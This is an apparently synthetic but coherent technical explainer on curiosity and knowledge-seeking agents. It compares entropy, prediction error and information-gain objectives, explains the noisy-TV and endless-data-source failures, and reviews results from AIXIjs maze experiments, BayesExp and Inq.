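# How information-seeking agents get stuck on noise and on endless data sources

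## What an information-seeking agent maximises, and how that can go wrong

An information-seeking agent aims, at least in part, to gain information rather than to collect a reward from outside. Theorists of idealised reasoners usually call such agents knowledge-seeking, while people who train game-playing programs speak of curiosity. The designer has to choose a measure of information, which the agent then acts to maximise. Several natural measures are highest when the agent is watching a screen of random static. Others lead the agent to a source that provides an endless supply of new information, none of it much use.

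### Why build one

A program learning a video game usually learns from the score. If the score moves only after a long run of correct moves, the program gets almost no feedback on the way there, and random play rarely reaches the first point. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) sets out the standard response, which is to add an intrinsic reward, one that the agent computes for itself:

$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \beta\, r^{i}_t$$

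Here $r^{e}_t$ is the outside reward at step $t$, $r^{i}_t$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ is a positive weight. While the outside reward is zero, the intrinsic reward alone determines what the agent does, however small $\beta$ is. A flaw in the intrinsic reward therefore does the most damage in tasks where outside reward is rare, which are the tasks that need an intrinsic reward.

The other motive is autonomy. Writing a reward by hand requires someone who already knows what the agent should achieve. When the environment supplies no reward and nobody has specified a goal, researchers often use an intrinsic motivation as the whole objective, as *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) explains. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) notes another advantage, which is that an agent with no outside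 reward faces no trade-off between exploring and using what it knows, because it only explores. By contrast, BayesExp, an agent in the same survey, pursues outside reward until the information it expects to gain passes a threshold, then explores for a while.

The idea dates back at least to Jürgen Schmidhuber's agents of 1991. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes how it changed. Early designs rewarded an agent for observations that surprised it. These designs had trouble with random sources, so researchers moved to rewarding learning progress (the improvement in the agent's predictions over time) or information gain. According to the paper, the idea matters now because developers ask language-model agents to propose hypotheses and run experiments, and these agents need some way to choose the experiment that would teach them most.

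### Beliefs, and what a percept does to them

The cleanest setting for all this is the one that Aslanides, Leike and Hutter use. The agent takes an action, the environment returns a percept (what the agent observes at that one time step), and the two repeat. The agent does not know which environment it is in. It has a model class, a set of hypotheses, each of which is one candidate description of the environment and gives a probability to every percept the agent might see next. The agent also gives each hypothesis $h$ a weight $w(h)$, its degree of belief that $h$ is the true one. Its overall forecast is the weighted average

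$$\xi(e) = \sum_h w(h)\,P(e \mid h)$$

and when a percept $e$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by how well that hypothesis predicted it:

$$w(h \mid e) = w(h)\,\frac{P(e \mid h)}{\xi(e)}$$

Suppose an agent flips a suspect coin, which is either fair or two-headed, and starts by giving each hypothesis a weight of 1/2. The probability of heads is 1/2 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is two-headed, so the agent's forecast for heads is 3/4. If the coin lands heads, the weight on "two-headed" rises to 2/3. If it lands tails, that weight falls to zero, since a two-headed coin cannot land tails.

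The forecast of 3/4 combines uncertainty and noise. Uncertainty is the agent's lack of knowledge about which hypothesis is true, and learning can reduce it. Noise is randomness in the outcomes, which learning cannot remove. (Much of the literature says "epistemic" for uncertainty and "aleatoric" for noise.) In the notation above, Aslanides and colleagues treat the agent as uncertain when a weight $w(h)$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, and an environment as noisy when it gives some percept a probability $P(e \mid h)$ strictly between 0 and 1. The forecast multiplies each weight by the matching probability and adds the results, so a reader cannot tell from 3/4 alone how much is uncertainty and how much is noise.

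How the agent uses its beliefs depends on what it maximises. A reward-driven agent of this type plans ahead to maximise the total reward it expects to receive from outside. Aslanides and colleagues stress that their knowledge-seeking agents keep the same beliefs and planning, and differ only in what they maximise instead of reward.

### Three candidates for that quantity

The surprise of a percept $e$ is $-\log_2 \xi(e)$, where $\xi(e)$ is the probability the agent gave it beforehand. For the suspect coin, heads has a surprise of 0.415 bits and tails 2 bits. The entropy of a probability distribution is its average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For the suspect coin's next flip, it is 0.811 bits. An entropy-seeking agent prefers percepts it thought improbable, whatever made them improbable.

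Prediction error measures how far a forecast was from the observation. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time, with heads scored as 1 and tails as 0. An agent that forecasts the average, 0.75, has a squared error of 0.0625 on heads and 0.5625 on tails. Prediction-error curiosity is an intrinsic reward equal to this kind of error. It suits neural networks because a network can compare a predicted image with the actual one without computing the probability of an image. Prediction error is also closely related to surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) puts 18 definitions from neuroscience and machine learning into one framework. It shows that if the forecast is a bell curve with the same fixed width in every direction, squared error rises strictly with surprise. The two then rank all percepts identically, so an agent rewarded for error will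 behave mostly like one rewarded for surprise.

Information gain is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the hypotheses. The simplest measure is the fall in the entropy of the weights. With the suspect coin the agent starts with 1 bit of entropy, since it has two equally weighted hypotheses. Heads leaves it at 2/3 against 1/3, an entropy of 0.918 bits, so the gain is only 0.082. Tails leaves no doubt at all, for a gain of 1 bit. Heads comes up three times in four by the agent's own reckoning, and the expected gain is

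$$\tfrac{3}{4}(0.082) + \tfrac{1}{4}(1) = 0.311 \text{ bits.}$$

*Towards Information-Seeking Agents* (Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler, 2016) opens with the game Twenty Questions, in which the player tries to maximise the same quantity. Each answer gives at most 1 bit of information, and a question reaches that maximum when it splits the remaining candidates evenly.

A single observation can have a negative gain by this measure. Suppose the agent is 90% sure the coin is fair and then sees heads. Its confidence falls to 82%, and the entropy of its beliefs rises from 0.469 to 0.684 bits. Some writers prefer a measure that is never negative, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old beliefs to the new ones, which has the same expected value. Itti and Baldi call this divergence "surprise" in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*. Their usage has caused a fair amount of confusion, so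 from here on "surprise" always means improbability, not a change of belief.

The case Itti and Baldi give for separating the two ideas is short and, I would have thought, decisive on its own terms.

A datum that is very improbable under each of two rival hypotheses has enormous surprise, but if it is equally improbable under both, Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* retells this point as the "snow-screen paradox", in which the exact pattern of static on an untuned television is about as improbable as a percept can be, no matter how long one has been watching.

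Another option used in recent systems is novelty, which rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) compared novelty with information gain in agents with two kinds of learned world model, and information gain led to more thorough exploration with both kinds.

### Entropy splits into gain and noise

An exact identity connects entropy with information gain. Write $H(w)$ for the entropy of the agent's beliefs and $H(e)$ for the entropy of its forecast of the next percept. One can count the total entropy of hypothesis and percept together in two orders, starting from the hypothesis or starting from the percept, and the totals must agree:

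$$H(w) + \sum_h w(h)\,H(e \mid h) \;=\; H(e) + \sum_e \xi(e)\,H(w \mid e)$$

Now move one term across from each side:

$$H(e) - \sum_h w(h)\,H(e \mid h) \;=\; H(w) - \sum_e \xi(e)\,H(w \mid e)$$

The right-hand side is the expected fall in the entropy of the beliefs, which is the expected information gain. Information theorists call it the mutual information between percept and hypothesis and write it $I(e;h)$. So

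$$H(e) \;=\; I(e;h) \;+\; \sum_h w(h)\,H(e \mid h)$$

or in words, the entropy of the next percept equals the expected information gain plus the expected noise. Four coins show how differently the same entropy can divide:

| What the agent believes about the coin | Entropy of next flip (bits) | Expected noise | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equally likely fair or two-headed (the suspect coin) | 0.811 | 0.5 | 0.311 |
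| Equally likely two-headed or two-tailed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Certainly two-headed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent choosing between the fair coin and the suspect coin will flip the fair one if it maximises entropy, because that flip has 1 bit of entropy and the suspect coin's has 0.811. Maximising expected information gain leads it to flip the suspect coin instead, which offers 0.311 bits while the fair coin offers none. An agent driven by prediction error also picks the fair coin here, since the expected squared error is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.1875 for the suspect one.

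The coin with either two heads or two tails has the same entropy as the fair coin, and heads is equally surprising from both. But only the first coin's flip teaches the agent anything about the coin, and one flip is enough to reveal both sides. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove more generally that no formula can recover the change in belief from surprise alone, because the calculation requires the whole distribution of weights.

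Entropy-seeking works when every hypothesis in the model class is deterministic, because the noise term is then zero and entropy equals expected gain. Aslanides and colleagues therefore treat the entropy-seeking agent as a legitimate knowledge-seeker for deterministic environments. Bachman and colleagues trained their agents in such an environment. The agents uncovered an image a few pixels at a time to answer a question about it, and the design assumed that the answer to a given query never changes.

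Statisticians and machine-learning researchers also use the identity outside the study of agents. In active learning, a program chooses which examples a person should label for it. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, chose examples by computing the gain as entropy minus noise, which is much easier than tracking the entropy of the beliefs directly when there are infinitely many hypotheses. They explain that the gain is high where the overall forecast is uncertain but each hypothesis gives a confident prediction, which can only happen if those predictions differ. Where the predictions are all the same, the gain is zero, as *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes for continuous quantities. Splitting entropy into gain and noise remains standard, according to the survey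 *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026).

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics of this decomposition but object to its labels. The noise term is an average over what the agent currently believes, so it need not match the noise in the world. For example, the table gives the suspect coin 0.5 bits of noise, but the real coin has either 1 bit or none. They also object that the gain term is a poor measure of ignorance, since an agent with no idea of a coin's bias scores lower on it (0.28 bits) than one that has narrowed the coin down to two-headed or two-tailed (1 bit). This second objection matters less for an agent deciding what to look at, because that agent needs to know how much the next percept will teach it, and one flip does teach less about an unknown bias than about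 whether a coin is two-headed or two-tailed. Wimmer and colleagues note that Houlsby's group used the quantity for a different purpose from the one they are criticising.

A more serious limitation is that the split between noise and information gain depends on the agent's model class. Suppose an agent's hypotheses are all the possible sequences of a thousand heads and tails, equally weighted, with no hypothesis that the coin is random. Each hypothesis is deterministic, so the noise term is zero. Each of a thousand flips of a fair coin then rules out half of the remaining sequences and yields one bit of information gain. The arithmetic is correct, but the agent cannot represent the coin's randomness, so it counts all of that randomness as knowledge.

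### Two ways to get stuck

An agent that seeks entropy can become fixated on noise and keep flipping the fair coin. Every flip delivers 1 bit of entropy, however many came before, but none changes the agent's beliefs. The suspect coin also misleads this agent. A single tails proves the coin fair, so the agent has nothing left to learn from it, yet the entropy of the next flip rises from 0.811 bits to 1.

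Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes how noise distracts an entropy-seeking agent from telling environments apart. Aslanides's thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017), describes such agents as "hooked on noise" in front of a detuned television. The noisy television, a source of random images that an agent can watch or switch at will, has since become the standard test. The same failure can occur in programs that do not act in a world. Houlsby and colleagues point to active-learning programs that chose examples by entropy alone and kept requesting labels in regions where the labels were mostly random.

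A correct model does not by itself keep an agent from getting stuck on noise. An agent that knows a coin is fair makes the best possible forecast, but its squared error is still 0.25 on every flip. An objective that subtracts the noise helps, together with a model class that can recognise noise. Information gain is such an objective. In Itti and Baldi's model of visual attention, a continual shower of randomly coloured pixels kept exciting every low-level feature detector, but the measured change in belief soon died away.

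The other failure is that the agent gets stuck on sources that keep providing trivial information, and subtracting noise does not prevent this. Suppose the agent has a long printed list of random digits that it has not yet read. The digits are fixed, so each hypothesis about what the list contains predicts every digit with certainty, and the noise term is zero. Each new digit brings $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits, of genuine information gain, while an experiment that settles whether a drug works brings at most 1 bit. An agent that picks its next observation by expected gain will therefore keep reading the list until it reaches the end.

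A finite list does have an end because, by the identity, expected gains over any number of observations cannot add up to more than the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs. The agent can learn at most 1 bit from the suspect coin, however often it flips the coin. An inexhaustible source, one from which the expected information gain never ends, requires beliefs without such a limit. A coin whose bias could be any number between 0 and 1 is enough.

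*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) describes this failure precisely. A learner is estimating an unknown smooth curve from noisy measurements, and only the stretch between 0 and 1 matters. It assumes that the curve's heights are strongly correlated at neighbouring points and nearly independent at distant ones. Suppose it takes $M$ measurements, at the points $M, 2M, \ldots, M^2$. When $M$ is large, these points are far apart, so each measurement adds about half a bit of information about the curve, and the total grows without limit as $M$ increases. But the points are also far from the stretch that matters, and the information they provide about it shrinks to zero.

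Choosing training examples by information gain can lead to worse predictions than choosing them at random. When Bickford Smith and colleagues had a program choose by information gain from larger and larger pools of data, its predictions got worse, because larger pools contain more obscure examples, and those had the highest expected information gain.

The proposed remedy is to count only information that improves predictions on a specified range of inputs. This beat plain information gain on various datasets, with the widest margins where the pool of available data contained a lot of irrelevant material. But someone has to specify the range or assume that the pool is representative of the inputs that matter. That is a small requirement for a classifier with a known task, but it partly reintroduces the hand-written goal that an information-seeking agent was supposed to do without.

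## Knowledge-seeking agents in a grid world with a source of random signals

Researchers designed the first fully specified knowledge-seeking agents to work without a hand-written goal. They started from AIXI, an idealised reward-seeking agent that Marcus Hutter devised around 2000. AIXI's model class contains every computable environment. It gives each hypothesis $h$ a starting weight, or prior, of $2^{-K(h)}$, where $K(h)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $h$, so simpler environments start with more weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule and takes the actions with the highest expected reward.

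Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, criticised AIXI on two grounds. Its rewards have to come from a "teacher" who decides what the task is, so the agent is not fully autonomous. It can also settle permanently into bad behaviour. *AIXIjs* includes a demonstration of how this can happen to a Bayesian reward-seeker. The agent starts in the corner of a maze with no traps, but its prior assigns a high probability to the neighbouring squares being traps. It would lose 5 points a step forever in a trap, and it loses 1 point a step by waiting. So it stays in the corner and never discovers that the squares are safe.

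Orseau's agent forms beliefs and plans as AIXI does, but it has no reward and aims instead to explore its world completely. He proved that its behaviour converges on the best possible by its own standard for a class of horizon functions, which set how far ahead the agent looks at each age. *Universal knowledge-seeking agents* (Orseau, 2014), the journal version, adds that a design that needs a teacher is arguably an incomplete definition of a generally intelligent agent. The optimality results are for deterministic environments, where an agent can safely seek out whatever it thought improbable.

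### Three utilities

Knowledge-seeking agents come in three versions, whose utilities, in the notation used earlier, are

$$u_{\text{Square}}(e) = -\xi(e), \qquad u_{\text{Shannon}}(e) = -\log_2 \xi(e), \qquad u_{\text{KL}}(e) = H(w) - H(w \mid e)$$

The Square and Shannon agents are entropy-seeking agents that use only the forecast. Shannon's utility is the surprise of the percept, so its expected utility is the entropy of the forecast. Square's expected utility is $-\sum_e \xi(e)^2$, which is also highest when the forecast is spread evenly. This is −0.5 for a fair coin and −0.625 for the suspect coin, which is either fair or two-headed, so Square, like Shannon, chooses to flip the fair coin.

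The two agents value rare percepts differently. If a screen shows one of a thousand equally likely patterns, each pattern is worth about 10 bits to Shannon and −0.001 to Square. With a million patterns, the values are about 20 bits and −0.000001. Square's utility cannot exceed zero, while Shannon's has no upper limit, and this caused trouble when Aslanides tried to run the agents.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) introduced the Kullback–Leibler agent, which they designed for worlds that contain noise. Its utility is information gain. They showed that the agent does not count noise as information, learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take, and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

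The agent's name refers to the form that its expected utility takes. *AIXIjs* gives the derivation, which starts from the definition of expected gain:

$$\sum_e \xi(e)\,\big[H(w) - H(w\mid e)\big] = \sum_e \xi(e) \sum_h \big[w(h\mid e)\log_2 w(h\mid e) - w(h)\log_2 w(h)\big]$$

By Bayes' rule, $\xi(e)\,w(h\mid e) = w(h)\,P(e\mid h)$, which gives a new factor in front of the first logarithm. In the second term, $\xi(e)$ adds up to 1 over all percepts, and so does $P(e\mid h)$, so replacing one with the other leaves the total unchanged. Both logarithms now have the factor $w(h)P(e\mid h)$ and combine into

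$$\sum_h w(h) \sum_e P(e\mid h)\,\log_2 \frac{w(h\mid e)}{w(h)}$$

Bayes' rule also makes the ratio inside the logarithm equal to $P(e\mid h)/\xi(e)$, so the expected gain is

$$\sum_h w(h) \sum_e P(e\mid h)\,\log_2 \frac{P(e\mid h)}{\xi(e)} \;=\; \sum_h w(h)\,\mathrm{KL}(P_h \,\|\, \xi)$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $h$'s forecast from the mixture's. It is how many more bits of surprise the agent would have, on average, than an observer who knew $h$ to be true. For the suspect coin, the divergence is 0.208 bits for "fair" and 0.415 bits for "two-headed". The average is 0.311 bits, the same expected gain as before.

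The divergence between two forecasts is zero exactly when they are identical, so the expected gain is zero wherever the surviving hypotheses give the same forecast, however random that forecast is.

### Whether the agent can describe a coin toss

When every hypothesis is deterministic, entropy equals expected information gain, so the Shannon and Kullback–Leibler agents have the same preferences. Both count each random bit as knowledge, like the agent whose hypotheses were sequences of a thousand tosses. If the class has too many hypotheses to exhaust, they never stop doing so.

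A fair-coin hypothesis can stop this. Suppose an agent has seventeen hypotheses about a coin that is in fact fair. One hypothesis, with a weight of 1/2, is that the coin is fair. The other sixteen, with a weight of 1/32 each, are that the coin endlessly repeats one of the sixteen possible patterns of four tosses. At each of the first four tosses, the surviving patterns divide evenly between heads and tails, so the forecast has 1 bit of entropy. Half of that is expected noise, since the fair coin has half the weight, and the other half is expected gain. After four tosses only one pattern still fits, and it and the fair coin each have a weight of 1/2. This is the same situation as with the suspect coin, so the expected gain from the next toss is 0.311 bits. Once a toss breaks the pattern, the fair-coin hypothesis has all the weight and the expected gain is zero from then on. For a Shannon agent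 with the same beliefs, every toss from then on is again worth a full bit.

Suppose the agent no longer considers the fair-coin hypothesis and gives the sixteen patterns equal weight. Each of the first four tosses provides one bit of information, after which only one pattern remains. But a fair coin will soon deviate from that pattern, contradicting every hypothesis, and Bayes' rule then requires dividing by zero. If all the hypotheses must be deterministic, the designer can avoid this only by supplying sequences as long as the agent's life, and then the random source remains informative throughout.

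Adding the fair coin to the class does not always make the expected gain fade, because the prior matters too. Suppose the fair coin has a weight of 1/2 and the other half is spread evenly over all possible sequences of a thousand tosses. Together, those sequences give each toss a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, as the fair coin does, so no run of tosses can shift weight from the group to the fair coin. The expected gain stays at half a bit per toss up to the thousandth. For it to fade, the prior has to give some sequences more weight than others, as happens with the sixteen patterns, or with AIXI's prior, which gives shorter programs more weight. A patternless run of tosses is then evidence against the deterministic hypotheses.

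AIXI's own prior is a more striking example. It extends Ray Solomonoff's prior over sequences, which assigns each string the probability that a universal computer, given random bits as input, produces output beginning with that string. This probability is a sum over deterministic programs. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that the same prior can equally be written as a weighted mixture of probability distributions, including noisy ones such as fair coin flips.

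A Shannon or Square agent would behave the same way whether its hypotheses are programs or distributions, because the forecasts are the same. A Kullback–Leibler agent would behave differently in the two cases. If its hypotheses are the programs, a random bit eliminates about half of those that print what the agent has seen so far, so the bit counts as knowledge. If its hypotheses are the distributions, the agent soon treats the same bit as noise. The designer's choice of what counts as a hypothesis therefore determines whether the agent watches random signals, even when that choice doesn't change any prediction. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's agent uses noisy environments as hypotheses.

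### How much there is to learn

Since each gain is the entropy before a percept minus the entropy after it, the gains over a lifetime of $T$ steps cancel in pairs and leave

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{gain}_t = H(w_0) - H(w_T) \;\le\; H(w_0)$$

where $w_0$ is the prior. The last step holds because entropy over a countable class is never negative, and it gives the ceiling on total gain mentioned earlier. The prior over the seventeen coin hypotheses has an entropy of 3 bits. The first four tosses bring 2 of these, and the agent can expect the last one from the tosses that follow.

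AIXI's prior has no such ceiling because its entropy is infinite. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) used $2^{-K(h)(1+\varepsilon)}$ in place of $2^{-K(h)}$, and explained that a positive $\varepsilon$ makes the entropy finite. A comparison with another distribution shows why the original entropy is infinite. If the environments are numbered 2, 3, 4 and so on, weights proportional to $1/(n \log^2 n)$ have a finite sum but infinite entropy. For any computable distribution, including this one, AIXI's prior gives every environment at least some fixed fraction of the weight that the distribution gives it. For small weights, the contribution $x\log(1/x)$ that a weight $x$ makes to the entropy grows with $x$, so the entropy of AIXI's prior must be infinite too. The extra factor $2^{-\varepsilon K(h)}$ shrinks the small weights enough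 for the entropy sum to converge.

An agent cannot rank plans that all have infinite value, so it needs a horizon or a discount. Leike and Hutter give it a finite lifetime, which may depend on its current age, and count only gains within it. With $|E|$ possible percepts, the percepts from $k$ steps have at most $k\log_2|E|$ bits of entropy, so the expected gain is finite. Discounting, which multiplies later gains by weights with a finite sum, also keeps the expected gain finite. Neither method limits what the agent gains over its whole existence, since the horizon can move forward as the agent ages.

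This does not bring back the noise problem, provided that the class is countable and the true hypothesis has some positive weight $w^*$. The agent's forecast for any run of data is a sum, and one of its terms is $w^*$ times the probability of that run under the true hypothesis. The agent's total surprise therefore exceeds that of an observer who knew the truth by at most $\log_2(1/w^*)$ bits, however long it watches. If the true hypothesis is "fair coin" and it starts with a weight of 1/1024, the excess never passes 10 bits. Hypotheses that keep any weight must end up making the same forecasts as the truth, so the expected information gain from static shrinks toward zero. The total gain can be infinite only if there are other things to learn, or if the gains shrink too slowly to have a finite sum.

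### The agents in a maze

*AIXIjs* is also the name of the software John Aslanides wrote for his thesis to run these agents in a web browser. He placed them in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. At each step the agent observes which of the four neighbouring squares are walls and receives a number of points. One square contains a dispenser, which looks like any empty square but gives 100 points with probability 0.75 on each step the agent spends there. A knowledge-seeking agent treats the points as just another part of the percept.

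All the agents chose their actions by Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, the program simulated 600 futures, each six steps long, including how the simulated percepts would change the agent's beliefs.

In one experiment, Aslanides tried to trap the entropy-seeking agents by putting a noise tile next to the starting square. The tile emitted random percepts from an alphabet so large that each one was less probable than anything the agent expected elsewhere. The Square and Shannon agents kept watching the tile and stopped exploring. The Kullback–Leibler agent explored the maze as usual, because watching the tile would not have changed its beliefs.

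The noise tile confirms the theory, but Aslanides designed it for that purpose. A more informative experiment used the ordinary maze, where the dispenser was the only source of noise. With each of two models, he ran each agent 50 times for 200 steps and recorded the share of reachable squares it visited. In the location model, the agent knows the map and knows that there is exactly one dispenser, and is uncertain only about where it is. In the tile model, the agent has to learn separately whether each square is empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. The table gives the average share explored, with the standard deviation across runs.

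| Agent | Tile model | Location model |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | 98.8% (± 0.9) | 77.2% (± 20.6) |
| Square | 86.9% (± 7.8) | 66.2% (± 27.4) |
| Shannon | 72.7% (± 10.0) | 65.9% (± 29.6) |

Under the location model, the agent knows where the dispenser is after a single reward and puts all its weight on one hypothesis. It can then predict everything in the maze except whether the dispenser will dispense a reward on a given step. That outcome is pure noise with an entropy of 0.811 bits per step, and every other square has zero entropy. The Shannon and Square agents therefore stay on the dispenser for the rest of the run. The dispenser is a normal feature of the environment, not a deliberate trap, and the agents get stuck on it only because they have finished learning about it.

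At the same moment, the Kullback–Leibler agent has nothing left to learn, so every action has an expected gain of zero. The program breaks ties at random, so the agent wanders. Aslanides attributes at least part of the agent's lead under this model to the new squares it reaches by wandering. The lead is about 11 percentage points, a little over twice its standard error, so the evidence for it is only moderate.

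With at most 100 possible locations for the dispenser, the agent starts with at most $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, of uncertainty. If it finds the dispenser early, it resolves all of that uncertainty, and visiting the remaining squares would teach it nothing. The 77.2% is therefore also not a failure to learn. The large standard deviations come mostly from differences in when each run found the dispenser.

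The tile model is a better test because an agent that finds one dispenser learns nothing about the other squares. The Kullback–Leibler agent kept exploring and had covered over 90% of the maze, on average, after 100 steps. It finished about 12 points ahead of the Square agent, roughly eleven times the standard error.

The entropy-seekers also explored more under this model, and a calculation suggests why. When the agent knows that an unvisited square is not a wall, the model gives the square an even chance of being a dispenser. For the Shannon agent, finding out is worth 1 bit, more than the 0.811 bits it gets from a dispenser it already knows. Exploring can therefore be worth more than the noise as long as there are unvisited squares within reach.

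Shannon's 72.7% is harder to interpret. The search method has to scale utilities by their highest and lowest possible values, and Shannon's utility has no highest value. Aslanides set the limit at 1,000 bits, the surprise of a percept with a probability of about $10^{-301}$. Scaling by such a large limit makes the usual differences in utility between plans tiny, so the search chooses which plans to simulate almost indiscriminately. He suspected this caused some of Shannon's poor performance. The comparison between Kullback–Leibler and Square is easier to interpret because both have bounded utilities.

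Aslanides also could not explain one result. Under the location model, the two entropy-seekers collected more points than the reward-seeker, an agent whose goal was to collect points. The entropy-seekers have an accidental advantage, because the only source of noise in this maze is also the only source of reward. But the reward-seeker had the same prior and the same planner, and Aslanides had expected its score to be an upper limit for the others. Giving its planner 2,000 simulated futures instead of 600 made little difference. He thought a bug was implausible and left the question open. This unexplained result is a reason to be cautious about interpreting small differences between these agents.

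Aslanides and colleagues illustrate a longer run in which the Kullback–Leibler agent with the tile model had seen over 90% of a maze by step 440 and was still gaining information from squares it had already visited. An agent that has found a square empty on $n$ visits puts the chance that it is a dispenser at $1/(n+2)$. That chance is 1/3 after one visit and 1/12 after ten, but it never reaches zero, so the agent still gains a little information from each return visit. This is a small example of an endless data source, and the continued gains have nothing to do with noise.

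### What the guarantee depends on

The proof that a Kullback–Leibler agent ignores noise and learns its environment requires that the true environment is in the model class, that the agent updates exactly by Bayes' rule, and that it can find the best plan.

If the agent's hypothesis class doesn't include the true environment, the agent can mistake noise for knowledge, as in the coin example, where every hypothesis was deterministic. AIXI's class is meant to make this unlikely by including every computable environment. Even then, the agent learns to predict but may never settle on a single hypothesis. *AIXIjs* gives the example that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. There is a version of this hypothesis for every future Tuesday, so no amount of observation can refute them all.

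Exact updating was infeasible even in a 10-by-10 maze, since a 6-by-6 grid with only two kinds of square already has $2^{36}$, or about 70 billion, possible layouts. The tile model avoids listing them by treating the squares as independent. The entropy of beliefs still took too much computation under this model, so Aslanides took each square's estimated chance of being a dispenser, rescaled these chances to add up to 1, and computed the entropy of the result. The agent that explored 98.8% of the maze was therefore maximising an approximation to information gain. The theorem does not cover this approximation, though it worked well in the maze.

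Leike and Hutter worked out how far from computable the ideal agents are. They assume a finite lifetime and AIXI's model class, and their results are the same for the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking agent. For any fixed margin of error, there is a limit-computable policy within that margin of the best. An ordinary program can keep producing guesses at this policy's next action, and the guesses eventually stop changing, but the program has no way to detect that they have stopped. For an exactly optimal policy, they could prove only a weaker result, one level higher in the standard hierarchy of uncomputable problems. Reaching that level takes a machine that can already solve problems no ordinary program can, such as determining whether any given program will ever halt. They left open whether the result could be improved, but expected that it could not.

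They also found another way for an entropy-seeker to go wrong, this time without any random percepts. Some programs stop producing output, so AIXI's prior leaves a little probability for the possibility that no percept arrives at all. Suppose there are two equally weighted hypotheses and two actions. Action A returns a percept with probability 0.1, which is always 0 under one hypothesis and always 1 under the other. Action B returns 0 with probability 0.5 under both. In every other case the environment ends. Only action A can tell the hypotheses apart. But if the agent applies the entropy formula to the probabilities of 0 and 1 as they stand, action A scores

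$$-2 \times 0.05 \log_2 0.05 = 0.432$$

and action B scores $-0.5\log_2 0.5 = 0.5$, so the agent chooses B and learns nothing. The remedy is to rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Action A then scores 1 bit and action B scores zero. Leike and Hutter use the rescaled version in their definitions of both agents.

### Rationing the search for information

Most designers treat information as a means to reward. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp pursues reward but interrupts this with bursts of exploration, for which it uses the Kullback–Leibler agent. At each step it computes the expected information gain of the best exploratory plan. If this exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, it follows that plan for an effective horizon, the number of steps after which at most a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the total discount weight remains. Otherwise it takes one reward-seeking step and checks again.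 The threshold falls towards zero over time.

A burst can be long. If each step counts for 99% as much as the one before, as in the maze experiments, and the threshold is 0.01, the effective horizon is 459 steps. The planner in those experiments looked six steps ahead, and *AIXIjs* uses six steps as a stand-in for the length of a burst. BayesExp's guarantee also depends on the type of discounting, because it requires an effective horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. According to Leike and Hutter, geometric discounting (a fixed percentage per step) meets this condition, while harmonic and power discounting do not.

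The bursts become rare because the total expected gain is bounded. Each burst starts only when the agent expects to gain more than $\varepsilon_t$ bits, so an agent with $H(w_0)$ bits to learn can expect at most about $H(w_0)/\varepsilon_t$ bursts by time $t$. With 6.6 bits to learn and a threshold of 0.1 bits, the limit is about 66 bursts. Multiplying the number of bursts by their length and dividing by $t$ gives the share of its life that the agent spends exploring, which shrinks to zero as long as the threshold does not fall too fast. BayesExp is therefore weakly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the gap between its expected reward and the best achievable, averaged over its lifetime, goes to zero. Leike and Hutter do not expect BayesExp itself to be limit computable, but they constructed a limit computable version by replacing its optimal policies with nearly optimal ones.

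Cohen, Catt and Hutter wanted the gap itself to go to zero with probability 1, and not merely its average. Earlier work had shown that no deterministic policy can achieve this across all computable environments. Their agent, Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), therefore explores at random. It considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, each of which is the $m$-step plan with the highest expected gain $V$. At each step it takes the next action of a given expedition with probability

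$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta V\right\}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. It also gives a chance to expeditions that began up to $m-1$ steps ago, so there are $m$ of each length. The first term in the brackets is a cap, and the caps over all lengths and starting times add up to exactly 1, so the probabilities can never exceed 1 in total. Whatever is left over goes to the action with the best expected reward.

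The second term makes exploration fade because a prior with finite entropy limits how much information the agent can gain. $V$ therefore falls to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. This is why Cohen and colleagues needed the modified prior. They proved that Inq meets their stronger standard as long as the true environment is in the class and the agent does not become increasingly far-sighted over time.

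The drawback is that Inq is slow to start anything that takes several steps, because it decides again at every step whether to continue an expedition. The probability of choosing a three-step expedition is capped at 1/36 at each step, so the chance of choosing it three times in a row is at most 1 in 46,656. Cohen and colleagues accept this because an agent that committed to long expeditions would keep sacrificing reward to them.

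They also acknowledge that optimality in the limit guarantees little about performance. An agent that destroys itself on the first step still meets the standard, because it then gets zero reward whatever it does. No computable policy is strongly optimal in the limit across all computable environments.

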